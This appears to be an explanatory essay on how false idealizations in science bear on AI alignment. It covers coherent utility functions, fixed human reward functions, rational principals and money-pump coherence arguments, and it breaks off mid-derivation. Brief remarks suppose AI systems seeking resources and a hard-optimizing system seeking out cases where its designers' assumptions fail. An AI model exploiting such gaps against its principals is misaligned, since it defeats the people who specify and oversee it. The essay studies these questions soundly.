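# Useful false idealizations in alignment research and when they mislead

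## What is an idealization, and which ones does alignment research rely on?

An idealization is an assumption that researchers know is false but make deliberately because it helps them understand or predict what they are studying. Physicists treat planets as perfect spheres, biologists treat populations as infinite, and economists treat buyers as fully rational. Three idealizations are especially common in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want: that an AI has a coherent utility function, that a human has a fixed reward function, and that the human giving the instructions is rational. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what false assumptions can contribute to an inquiry, and their distinctions are useful to know before learning the alignment terms.

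### The ideal gas

The usual example is the ideal gas. Real gas molecules take up room and exert forces on one another. A physicist who wants to relate pressure to temperature imagines point particles instead, with no size and no forces between them, and derives

$$PV = nRT$$

where $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $n$ the amount of gas in moles, $T$ temperature and $R$ a constant that is the same for every gas. The law is roughly right for most gases and breaks down at low temperatures and high pressures. The van der Waals equation does better:

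$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constant $b$ accounts for the volume of the molecules and $a$ for the attraction between them, and both differ from gas to gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the two equations agree to within about half a percent. In one litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 22.7 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 20.1 bar.

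In *Idealization and Many Aims*, the philosopher of science Angela Potochnik distinguishes a false assumption from the model it makes possible. For example, the assumption that a gas consists of point particles is not even approximately true of any gas, but the gas law that follows from it is approximately true of many gases.

Abstraction, unlike idealization, omits features of a system without misrepresenting them. For example, a model of the solar system that gives only each planet's position over time omits colour and chemistry, whereas one that treats the planets as perfect spheres distorts their shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* attributes this strict sense of "abstraction" to some philosophers. Others, including Nancy Cartwright, use the word more loosely, so that it also covers neglecting a cause that matters. The strict sense is more useful for alignment,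 because a model that doesn't specify whether a person makes mistakes is very different from one in which she makes none.

An idealization also differs from an approximation, a distinction the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher John Norton. An approximation describes the real thing inexactly, while an idealization puts a second, usually imaginary, thing in its place. "The pendulum on the wall has a period of roughly two seconds" is an approximation. Calculating the period of a pendulum with a massless string and a bob of no size, and applying the answer to the one on the wall, is an idealization.

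### Three kinds, and perhaps a fourth

People idealize for different reasons, and the reason determines how long they may keep the false assumption. Michael Weisberg's "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007) gives the standard classification. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) illustrates each kind with an example.

*Galilean* idealization simplifies a problem with the intention of correcting the simplification later. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall in a vacuum. He didn't have one, so he used the least resistant medium he could get and assumed that bodies fall through it in much the same way. The justification is practical, so it lasts only until better mathematics or equipment makes the simplification unnecessary. Replacing the false assumption with a more accurate one is called de-idealization, and there is disagreement about how much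 of it scientists must do. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have set the standard unrealistically high, and that checks well short of fully reversing an idealization can still justify a model.

*Minimalist* idealization keeps only the causes that make a difference to what is being explained. For example, Boyle's law (at constant temperature, the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume) can be derived by assuming that the molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but in a gas at low pressure, including the collisions would not change the predictions. Nobody expects later science to remove the assumption, because the aim is to isolate the causes that matter.

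In *multiple-models* idealization, researchers build several incompatible models because no single one serves every aim. A more precise model, for instance, tends to be less general. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three models that contradict one another because it has found that using all three predicts the weather better than using any one. Unlike truths, however, useful falsehoods can't safely be asserted together. The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives an example from physics in *Replies* (2020). It is reasonable to treat an atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some purposes and as something with a rigid shell for others, but nobody gains anything by asserting both at once.

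Elliott-Graves and Weisberg stress in *Idealization* (2014) that each of the three kinds of idealization has its own justification, so a defence of one may not work for another.

Rohwer and Rice think the list is missing one item. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s to address why animals of one species often hold back when they fight, although the winner of an all-out fight would seem to leave more offspring. In the game, a Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, and a Dove displays and retreats if the other side escalates. Suppose the resource adds $V$ to an animal's fitness and an injury subtracts $C$, with $C$ larger than $V$. A lone Hawk does very well among Doves, but a lone Dove also does better than its neighbours in a population of Hawks, because the Hawks keep injuring each other. The population settles where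 both strategies do equally well, which happens when the share of Hawks is $V/C$. The population in the model is infinite and reproduces asexually, and no real species comes close to fitting it. But the question was whether selection on individuals *could* produce restraint at all, and more realism would add nothing to the answer. Rohwer and Rice call such a model explanatory without being an explanation. A good deal of alignment theory similarly shows that some failure is possible under simple assumptions, but not that it will happen in a particular system.

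### Does the falsity itself help?

Everyone in this literature agrees that idealized models are useful and that they must meet some standard of accuracy. They disagree about whether the false part of a model contributes anything to its usefulness.

Potochnik holds that it does. She argued for this in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) and does so again in *Abandoning Veritism* (2026), which opposes "veritism", the view that explanation requires truth. An explanation has to produce understanding in somebody, and people understand by grasping patterns. Any real event has so many causes that a full description would obscure the pattern, so scientists "lie a little bit" about the causes they are not asking about. Often they cannot simply leave those causes out. A game-theoretic model of cooperation needs some rule for how strategies pass from one generation to the next, so the modeller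 assumes, falsely, that strategies spread in proportion to their success.

Potochnik's best evidence is that scientists keep using idealizations when more accurate models are available. The van der Waals equation dates from the nineteenth century, yet people still explain the pressure in a balloon with $PV = nRT$. If truth were the only aim, the more accurate equation should have replaced the ideal gas law. Her explanation is that the ideal gas law shows a single pattern across all gases, which the van der Waals constants $a$ and $b$ obscure because they differ from gas to gas. For example, the pressure in a can of hairspray left in a hot car rises because the temperature rises while the volume stays fixed. The molecules do attract each other, but the explanation doesn't need to include that.

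Elgin reaches a similar conclusion. In *True Enough* (2017) she calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". No actual gas is ideal, for example, but the ideal gas model highlights features that actual gases have. Her *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) goes further and argues that some details *ought* to be neglected, because too much information hides the regularity. She wants scientists to accept these falsehoods without believing them, where accepting a proposition means being willing to reason from it.

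On the other side, Michael Strevens holds that the false part of a model shows which factors make no difference, while the explanation comes from the part that matches reality. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) describes this as the standard view, on which distortions are harmless because they affect only what is irrelevant. Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists entirely of true propositions, and that idealizations help without being part of it. Kareem Khalifa requires only approximate truth and treats idealizations as aids for limited minds.

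The most detailed reply takes on the gas law directly. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, drop the assumption that particles do not interact and start from the virial equation, which statistical mechanics yields without it:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

$N$ is the number of particles and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, so $Nk$ equals $nR$. The term with $B$ covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with $C$ covers triplets, and so on. When the gas is thin and hot, $V$ is large and every term after the 1 approaches zero, which leaves the ideal gas law. A physicist can therefore learn that the interactions don't matter without assuming that they don't exist. On this account, the assumption only saves effort. If the extra terms had not vanished, the same assumption would have wrongly implied that the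 interactions were irrelevant.

Elgin argued against a similar proposal, that one could always replace the law with "approximately $PV = nRT$", because the hedged version cannot always serve as a premise in the inferences where scientists use the law. Potochnik concedes that a determined veritist can keep the position, but complains that it doesn't explain scientists' actual habits. Sullivan and Khalifa seem to have the better account of what *justifies* the gas law, and Potochnik the better account of why people keep using it.

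Strevens allows an idealization to distort only factors that make no difference to the result, while Potochnik also allows it to distort factors that do make a difference, so long as they are incidental to the question. On her view, a biologist asking what natural selection contributed to a trait may assume an infinite population, which rules out chance fluctuations, even if chance also contributed, but may not assume it when asking what chance contributed. Alignment researchers mostly need Potochnik's more permissive standard, because human error and changes of mind affect what people choose. They also have no equivalent of the virial equation, since no accurate theory of human choice, or of what training produces inside a large neural network, lets them compute the size of the terms they have dropped.

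### The vocabulary of alignment

A system's **policy** is the rule that maps every situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. A chess program's policy maps a position to a move. A language model's policy maps the text so far to a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

A **utility function** assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Where chance comes in, the quantity of interest is expected utility, the average over possible outcomes $o$ of an action $a$, weighted by their probabilities:

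$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

A delivery robot can choose between two routes. If it takes the main road, it is certain to deliver the parcel on time, which has utility 7. If it takes a shortcut, it delivers the parcel early with probability 0.8 (utility 10) and loses it with probability 0.2 (utility 0). The shortcut has expected utility 8, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes it. Preferences are coherent when they can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Among other things, this rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

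A **reward function** is a rule that scores states or actions. In reinforcement learning, engineers let a policy act, score the results, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers also use reward functions to represent what a person wants, with higher scores for the states that person would like to see. Training a system on a reward function isn't enough to show that the system has that function as its utility function. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the resulting policy may not contain it or anything resembling it.

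The **principal** is the person or body on whose behalf an AI acts. A household robot might have one principal. A commercial chatbot has several, including the company that trained it, the business that deploys it and the user. These principals do not always want the same thing.

**RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way of training language models to be helpful. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a person marks which is best. Engineers collect many of these comparisons and use them to fit a reward function, usually a second neural network, that gives high scores to the kind of answer people picked. Then they train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well.

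### The three assumptions

*The AI has a coherent utility function.* This assumption about the AI is that everything it does is an attempt to maximize expected utility, under one fixed assignment of values to outcomes. Researchers use it mainly to predict behavior, especially that of systems more capable than any that exist. If a researcher knows what such a system maximizes, she can work out what it will do in situations nobody has tested. People make the assumption when they reason about what a trained model will do next. Training doesn't require it, since engineers do not write a utility function into a language model and RLHF works without assuming that the model has one. Defenders of the assumption often treat it as a minimalist idealization because they think that, once a system is capable enough, its goals are the cause that matters.

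*The human has a fixed reward function.* This idealization assumes that a single scoring rule underlies what a person says and does, that it stays the same from day to day, and that the AI's behaviour does not change it. This gives a learning algorithm a definite target. Ordinary RLHF relies on this assumption, usually in a stronger version, since engineers fit a single function to comparisons made by many people.

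*The human giving the instructions is rational.* In the pure form of this idealization, the human always picks what best serves her goals. Most researchers use a softer form in which she is noisily rational, meaning she picks better options more often than worse ones, and her random errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. Researchers use the assumption to infer goals from behaviour, since nobody can observe goals directly. Many of them treat it as a Galilean idealization, to be replaced once someone has a better model of how people err.

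The assumptions about goals and about choices can fail independently. A chess player who blunders away her queen has a steady goal but has chosen badly. Someone who takes a job for the money and ends up caring about the work may have chosen well at every step, judged by the goals she had at the time, even though those goals changed. But an AI that has to infer goals from choices cannot tell which assumption has failed. If it assumes the chess player is rational, it will treat her blunder as evidence that she wanted to lose her queen.

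## How can a useful false assumption be told from a misleading one?

The best-known test is whether a theory predicts accurately. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory can't be judged by how realistic its assumptions are. Critics had objected to the textbook assumption that business owners calculate the price and output that maximize their profits. Friedman answered that owners only need to behave *as if* they did, just as an expert billiard player shoots as if he had done the geometry. He claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a lot using few factors and has to ignore almost all the others. He wrote that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes.

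On Friedman's view, an economist can learn that she may ignore eye colour but not costs only by adding each factor to the theory and checking whether the predictions get closer to what firms actually do. Which factors she may ignore can also change with the circumstances. *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) recounts Friedman's example of a tax on cigarettes. An economist might predict the tax's effect on prices in peacetime by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, but in wartime it might be better to treat them as monopolists, because each firm then cares more about its reputation and market share.

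People usually remember the essay for its slogan. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, calls the essay "a pool of ambiguous and inconsistent ingredients". Some parts are much more careful than the slogan, and the most careful is the passage about falling bodies.

### Dropping two balls

Without air, a body dropped from a height $h$ lands after

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

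where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A fall of 20 metres takes 2.02 seconds. A steel ball 4 centimetres across takes 2.03 seconds in air, so the formula is excellent. A table-tennis ball is the same size, but it takes about 2.9 seconds and lands at less than half the speed that the formula predicts.

The air pressure is the same in both cases, so Friedman was right that a physicist can't tell whether she can use the formula by checking whether the pressure is close enough to zero.

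Here, though, a better theory is available. If drag grows with the square of speed, the time is

$$t = \frac{v_t}{g}\cosh^{-1}\!\left(e^{gh/v_t^2}\right)$$

where $v_t$ is the ball's terminal speed, at which drag balances weight. It is about 85 metres per second for the steel ball and 8.6 for the table-tennis ball. When the ratio $gh/v_t^2$ is small, this equation turns into the simple formula, with an error of about one sixth of the ratio. For the steel ball the ratio is 0.027 and the error is half a percent. For the table-tennis ball the ratio is 2.6, and the simple formula is useless. It also fails for the steel ball if the drop is long enough: a fall of one kilometre takes about 17.6 seconds, and the formula gives 14.3.

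The long drop shows a weakness in judging assumptions by predictions alone. Someone who had only ever dropped steel balls from roofs would have seen the formula predict every fall correctly, and could not tell from those results that it fails for a table-tennis ball or a drop of a kilometre. She needs to know why the formula works to identify its limits.

A theory can also predict correctly for the wrong reasons. Caamaño Alegre quotes the economist Tony Lawson, who derives the true conclusion that all polar bears are white from the premises that all polar bears eat snow and all snow-eaters are white. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data. William Wimsatt complains in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987) that biologists who model evolution as optimization often choose the parameter values that make a simple model match the data, and seldom check whether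 those values occur in nature.

Another problem with Friedman's test is that alignment researchers often can't run it. They can check a model of human choice against the choices people go on to make, but they can't check a prediction about a system more capable than any that exists.

### What "assume" can mean

An economist who writes "assume that the budget is balanced" may mean that it makes no detectable difference whether the budget is balanced, that what follows applies only to governments with balanced budgets, or that she will put the deficit in later. The philosopher Alan Musgrave gave this example in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), where he argued that Friedman had failed to tell these meanings apart and that Friedman's slogan is false for all three.

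A *negligibility* assumption is the claim that a factor's effect on the thing under study is too small to matter. The claim that air makes no noticeable difference to how long a ball takes to fall is true of the steel ball and false of the table-tennis ball, and anyone can test it. A theory gains nothing when such a claim is false.

A *domain* assumption limits which cases the theory covers. Here, the simple formula applies only where air makes no noticeable difference, so the table-tennis ball no longer refutes the theory. But a theory that covers hardly any real cases is hard to test and not very informative, so here too a less realistic assumption makes the theory less significant.

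A *heuristic* assumption is a step in a calculation. For example, a physicist ignores the effects of air in the first round and adds them in the second. The assumption can be as false as she likes, provided she actually does the second round.

An assumption can change from one kind to another for good reasons. Newton at first neglected the planets' pull on one another because he judged it too small to matter. Once astronomers' observations became precise enough for it to matter, the same assumption became the first step towards a theory of how the planets disturb each other's orbits. Musgrave worried that, under criticism, a negligibility assumption may become a domain assumption and then a merely heuristic one without anyone noticing, while people go on using the same conclusions.

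This could happen with the assumption that the user is rational. A researcher might first claim that people's mistakes average out. When a psychologist objects, the researcher says that her method is for people who choose carefully. When somebody asks how many people do, she says that it is only a first model. Each defense is reasonable, but only the first would justify using the method on the general public.

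### Does the falsified factor make a difference?

Strevens's rule that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference can also serve as a test. Strevens (2020) extends the rule from explanation to forecasting and asks what a decision-maker can safely leave out of a model.

A factor can influence a result without making a difference in this sense. Air slows the steel ball by about a hundredth of a second, which is irrelevant to why the ball took roughly two seconds but fully explains why a laser timer recorded 2.03 seconds and not 2.02. Crooked Timber's *Idealisations in Economics* draws the same distinction between explaining why a quantity is roughly what it is and explaining its exact value. So one has to decide how precise the answer must be before applying the test.

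Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober gave the test a more practical form in 2002, proposing that an idealization is harmless if correcting it wouldn't make much difference to the predicted value. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, quotes this as a typical statement of a view he argues against, for reasons covered later in this section. A more mundane difficulty is that the test seems to require the corrected model. The drag equation shows that air resistance is negligible for the steel ball, but someone who already has that equation has little need for the test.

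An experimenter can drop both balls and time them without any theory of drag. Similarly, an alignment researcher can choose a simulated person's goals, add a bias, and measure how badly a learning algorithm misidentifies the goals. The simulated person is an idealization too, but a bad result is still informative, because if the algorithm fails with one simple bias, there is little reason to trust it with people who have many.

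### Does the conclusion survive different assumptions?

When nobody has the true model, comparing several simplified ones may help. The population biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that if models with different simplifying assumptions lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. He called such a result a "robust theorem".

The two balls provide an easy case. Suppose one physicist thinks that drag is proportional to speed and another thinks that it is proportional to the square of speed. They will disagree about landing times. In both models, however, a ball of mass $m$ accelerates at

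$$a = g - \frac{F(v)}{m}$$

where $F(v)$ is the drag at speed $v$. The balls are the same size, so $F(v)$ is the same for both. At any given speed the heavier ball therefore accelerates more, and it lands first. The physicists can agree on that without settling what the drag law is.

According to Weisberg (2006), the modeller must next identify the structure the models share, which here is a drag that depends on size and speed but not on mass. She must then show that real balls experience this kind of drag before she can apply the theorem to them.

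Wimsatt points out that disagreement between models is also useful. In a vacuum the two balls land together, so the conclusion that the heavier one lands first depends on there being some air. A modeller can identify this assumption by comparing all three models.

Robustness analysis can't detect an error that all the models share. Both physicists assumed that the air was still, so they won't learn what a gust of wind does to a table-tennis ball by trying more drag laws. Similarly, a researcher might prove that agents seek resources in a dozen environments, with short and long planning horizons and many utility functions. If every agent in these proofs maximizes expected utility, the proofs give no support to the assumption that a real AI will do so.

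### Learning from the misfit

Wimsatt asks whether a false model helps people find a better one, a question the other tests mostly ignore. He lists twelve ways it can. For example, two false models can mark the ends of a range in which the truth must lie. A model that leaves out some cause can also serve as a baseline, so that any departure from it measures the missing cause's effect. Biologists use models of evolution without natural selection as baselines of this kind. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, make a similar case from astrophysics, where comparing a real system with an idealized one shows which features of the real one matter.

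His main example is the mapping of genes. In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant, who worked on fruit flies with Thomas Hunt Morgan, had data on six mutations on the same chromosome. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes can swap segments, an event called a crossover. Genes far apart should be separated more often than genes close together, so Sturtevant used the frequency of separation as a measure of distance. If genes A, B and C lie in that order along a line, the frequency for A and C should equal the frequency for A and B plus the frequency for B and C.

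For genes close together, it was. For genes farther apart the total came out too small, and the shortfall grew with distance. That pattern pointed to its own cause. If two crossovers happen between A and C, the second undoes the first and the genes stay together, so nobody counts either. J. B. S. Haldane later worked out the size of the effect on the assumption that crossovers happen at random:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2D}\right)$$

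$R$ is the observed frequency of separation and $D$ is the true map distance, measured as the average number of crossovers. If two neighbouring stretches each have $D = 0.2$, $R$ is 16.5% for each. Adding the two frequencies predicts 33.0% for the combined stretch, while Haldane's formula predicts 27.5%.

The assumption that crossovers occur at random was also an idealization. Sturtevant found fewer double crossovers than chance would produce, and none between genes very close together. He inferred that one crossover prevents others nearby, and Morgan's group spent years investigating why.

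According to Wimsatt, this worked because the geneticists could *localize* the error, tracing it to one part of the model and repairing that part. He doesn't think every false model allows this. He thinks models that idealize or leave out a cause are the most productive, while a "totally wrong-headed" model, in which many of the things described don't exist, usually teaches very little. Much of the argument over utility functions is about which of these kinds of model they belong to. Defenders think a utility function simplifies something a capable AI will really have, and some critics think a capable AI will have no such thing.

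Wimsatt also warns that people tend to repair the part of a model they know best. Researchers who explain a system by its components often make the components more realistic when the fault lies in how they have modeled the environment.

### Do corrections improve the fit?

The philosopher Ernan McMullin used this sort of repair as a test. Making a model's assumptions more realistic should improve its fit if the model succeeds because it has got something right, but there is no reason to expect improvement if it succeeds by luck.

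Luo and Chua discuss McMullin's favourite case, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In its simplest form, an electron orbits a nucleus that stays still, as if the nucleus were infinitely heavy. The model also covers ionized helium, which has a single electron too, and implies that a certain constant in helium's spectrum should be exactly 4 times hydrogen's. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that real nuclei move a little. When he allowed for that, using the known masses, the ratio came out as 4.00163. A few years later Arnold Sommerfeld added the effects of relativity, and the model then accounted for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines.

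The model passed McMullin's test about as well as any model could, yet physicists gave it up within about a decade because electrons do not travel in orbits. The corrections had shown that the still nucleus and the slow electron were harmless simplifications, without showing that the rest of the model was true.

Some philosophers doubt that scientists can run the test in most cases. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued in 2019 that scientists usually start with something simple rather than removing things from a full description of the world, so they have no list of removed items to put back.

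Luo and Chua don't need such a list because they ask only for partial corrections. On their account, the more realistic model can come from a different family of models. For example, the early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry was to blame, but they had no practical way to reduce it bit by bit. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions, with no assumption of symmetry. Alignment researchers may have to rely on this kind of check, because they often have no way to change a model of a rational agent gradually into a model of a human.

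Even when a parameter measures how far an assumption is from the truth, a small value doesn't guarantee that the assumption's consequences are nearly true. Luo and Chua mention the cosmological constant, a number in Einstein's equations that gives empty space a slight curvature. A universe with a tiny constant is in most respects almost the same as one where the constant is zero, but some quantities related to energy jump when the constant reaches zero.

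### When the assumptions do all the work

Nancy Cartwright accepts that physicists need false assumptions but, as Caamaño Alegre reports, objects that economists often use them for a different purpose. Galileo's idealizations removed other influences, such as friction, so that he could see what gravity does by itself. Economic models include many assumptions because the result can't be derived without them. Economics has few general principles, so modellers add assumptions to compensate. One of Cartwright's examples is a model by Christopher Pissarides in which workers lose skills while they are unemployed. Its conclusion follows from around sixteen assumptions, but that doesn't establish whether it holds outside the model.

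Mäki gives an example of a useful false assumption from economics. In the nineteenth century, Johann Heinrich von Thünen imagined a single town on a featureless plain with the same soil and weather everywhere. Farmers near the town grow what is expensive to transport, and those farther away grow other things, so the land divides into rings. No such plain exists, but von Thünen left out the influence of rivers and hills so that he could study the cost of transport alone, and that cost still affects farmers who live near rivers and hills.

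The same distinction applies to assumptions about people. A researcher who assumes that a person's goals do not change during a ten-minute experiment removes a complication. But if she assumes that the person's errors follow a particular mathematical curve, her algorithm may be unable to produce any answer without that assumption. If so, she should expect a different curve to give a different answer.

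Rice goes further than Cartwright and objects to how most of these tests work. They require dividing the real system into factors that matter and factors that don't, dividing the model into accurate and inaccurate parts, and matching the accurate parts with the factors that matter. Rice argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided this way, because their false assumptions interact, distort nearly everything, and make the mathematics possible.

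The Hawk-Dove game from the previous section illustrates what he means. Its stable mixture of Hawks and Doves depends on the assumption that the population is infinite. In a finite population without mutation, chance will eventually eliminate one or the other. The model therefore can't be split into a false assumption and a true part that gives the result without it. A biologist can still say that a large population will stay near the predicted mixture for a very long time. That claim compares the model's behaviour with a real population's, and it doesn't require any part of the model to be accurate.

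Rice proposes that a badly distorted model can explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class. Physicists use this term for systems that show the same large-scale pattern despite differing in almost every detail. Changing one feature then has similar effects in the model and the real system. This is a sensible account of how such models can succeed, but it raises the standard of proof, because someone has to show that the two belong to the same class. The argument that all sufficiently capable agents end up maximizing expected utility, however they are built, is a claim of this kind.

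### Idealization or deception?

In *SIDEs*, Emily Sullivan (2024) applies this literature to methods for explaining the decisions of machine learning models too complicated for anyone to follow. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the model responds to them, and fits a simple linear formula to the responses. The applicant might then learn that her income counted heavily against her. The formula is false as a description of the model, and critics have concluded that such explanations "must be wrong" and that high-stakes decisions should not depend on them.

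Sullivan considers this too hasty because the ideal gas law is also false. She compares it with a model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, its builders let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. Both simplifications are false, but the Dutch one shifted blame from motorways to farms, and people wanted the model to assign that blame correctly. The institute later removed that simplification.

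Her framework has five parts. An evaluator first states the *purpose* of the idealization, which might be to understand the model or to help an applicant contest a decision. The evaluator then identifies the *practice* it belongs to, such as minimalist idealization, which keeps only the causes that matter, and the *ideals* behind that practice, such as simplicity. The fourth part is the *rules* that turn those ideals into something measurable, and the fifth is the *user-facing explanation*, which is what the affected person is told.

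When Sullivan applies Strevens's standard, the leading methods often fail. In one comparison she cites, the best method of this type agreed with the underlying model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers made LIME and a rival method, SHAP, hide the feature that most influenced the result. Disagreement in 15% of cases might be tolerable if it concerned minor matters, but hiding the main cause of a decision fails any version of the test. Strevens's standard may not suit every purpose, however. If an explanation is meant to tell the applicant how to get a loan next time, it matters most that the advice works.

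### Five questions

None of these tests works everywhere, but they suggest five questions to ask about any false assumption.

1. *What is the assumption for?* It may help to explain something, to predict it, to show that it is possible, or to specify a design. A model that only has to show a possibility can be wildly unrealistic, as long as nobody mistakes the possibility for a forecast. Design is the most demanding use. If engineers build a robot to treat its owner's choices as rational, the robot will go on doing so when she is drunk or has misread the label.

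2. *Would the truth change the conclusion enough to matter?* How much is enough depends on what people will do with the answer. An error of a hundredth of a second is nothing to someone with a stopwatch.

3. *In what range of cases?* The formula that works for a steel ball dropped from a roof fails for the same ball dropped from a kilometre up. In alignment, the cases that matter most are often outside the range that anyone has tested, and a system that optimizes hard may itself seek out the cases where the assumption fails.

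4. *Does the conclusion survive other assumptions?* The alternatives have to vary the assumption under suspicion. A hundred models that share it count as one.

5. *Can the assumption be relaxed?* If researchers can make it more realistic and the fit improves, they have some reason to think that the model was on to something. If they can't, they can still look for a different route to the same conclusion. Where there is neither, the conclusion may yet be true, but it depends entirely on an assumption that everyone knows to be false.

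## Do coherence arguments show that a capable AI will maximize a utility function?

People who expect a highly capable AI to maximize expected utility often argue that an agent that does anything else will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that a capable agent won't do that. This is a coherence argument. If it worked, researchers would have a reason to use expected utility to predict systems that nobody has built yet. Coherence arguments do show that some patterns of preference are wasteful, but not that an agent needs a utility function to avoid waste.

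### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences a utility function can represent. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. $X \succ Y$ means the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, and $X \succeq Y$ means it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$. The theorem has four axioms.

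1. *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
3. *Independence.* If $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of some third thing to both sides does not change which one the agent prefers.
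4. *Continuity.* If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, for which $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble that might lead to it, and none is so good that it would accept every gamble for it.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

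$$X \succeq Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\geq\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $X$.

We can work out utilities for the delivery robot described earlier from its preferences. We arbitrarily assign a utility of 10 to the best outcome, an early parcel, and 0 to the worst, a lost parcel. We then find the gamble between early and lost that the robot likes exactly as much as on-time delivery. If that gamble has a 70% chance of an early parcel, on-time delivery has a utility of 7.

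But suppose the robot takes the gamble when the chance of early delivery is above 80%, refuses it below 60%, and has no preference in between. It then has no preference between on-time delivery and either a 65% gamble or a 75% gamble, yet it prefers the 75% gamble to the 65% one. No single number for on-time delivery fits that pattern. Completeness rules the pattern out, and most of the dispute is over whether that requirement is justified.

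The theorem does not involve losing money or wasting resources. Anyone who uses it to predict an AI's behaviour has to add a reason why the AI would satisfy the axioms.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual reason is the money pump. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a job candidate who is offered three contracts in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the higher rank when the salaries are close, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she prefers C to A, because C pays much more.

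She starts with contract A. The dean lets her pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. (In Gustafsson's version, each swap costs $20.) She preferred the new contract at every step, but she ends up with the one she started with and three dollars less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid ending up back at A, three dollars poorer. She sees that if she buys B she will go on to buy A, and she would rather have C, so she buys C and stops. Gustafsson therefore redesigns the offers. First, the dean asks whether she will pay a dollar to keep A and end the trading. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, A for C. She knows that she would accept C at the end, so when he offers B, she is choosing between B and C, and she will take B. This means the opening offer is a choice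 between B and A minus a dollar. If she prefers A to B by more than a dollar, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

This is a good argument against cyclic preferences. It works on someone who knows everything that is coming and thinks it through.

### From money pumps to utility functions

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, tried to derive the rest of expected utility theory in the same way. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he claimed that an agent can avoid such vulnerabilities only if a utility function represents its preferences and it chooses by maximizing expected utility.

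Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the best-known coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, a hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for a transplant instead of ten dialysis machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. To avoid such waste, he has to behave as if he had a single price for a life, even if he finds that idea repugnant. There can be exceptions when an option costs more than is left in the budget. And if he thinks a child's life is worth more than an old person's, he has to trade one for the other at a consistent rate. Otherwise he could rearrange his spending to save more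 children without losing any old people, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky supports independence with a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, these preferences require

$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.45\,u(\$5\text{m}) > 0.5\,u(\$1\text{m})$$

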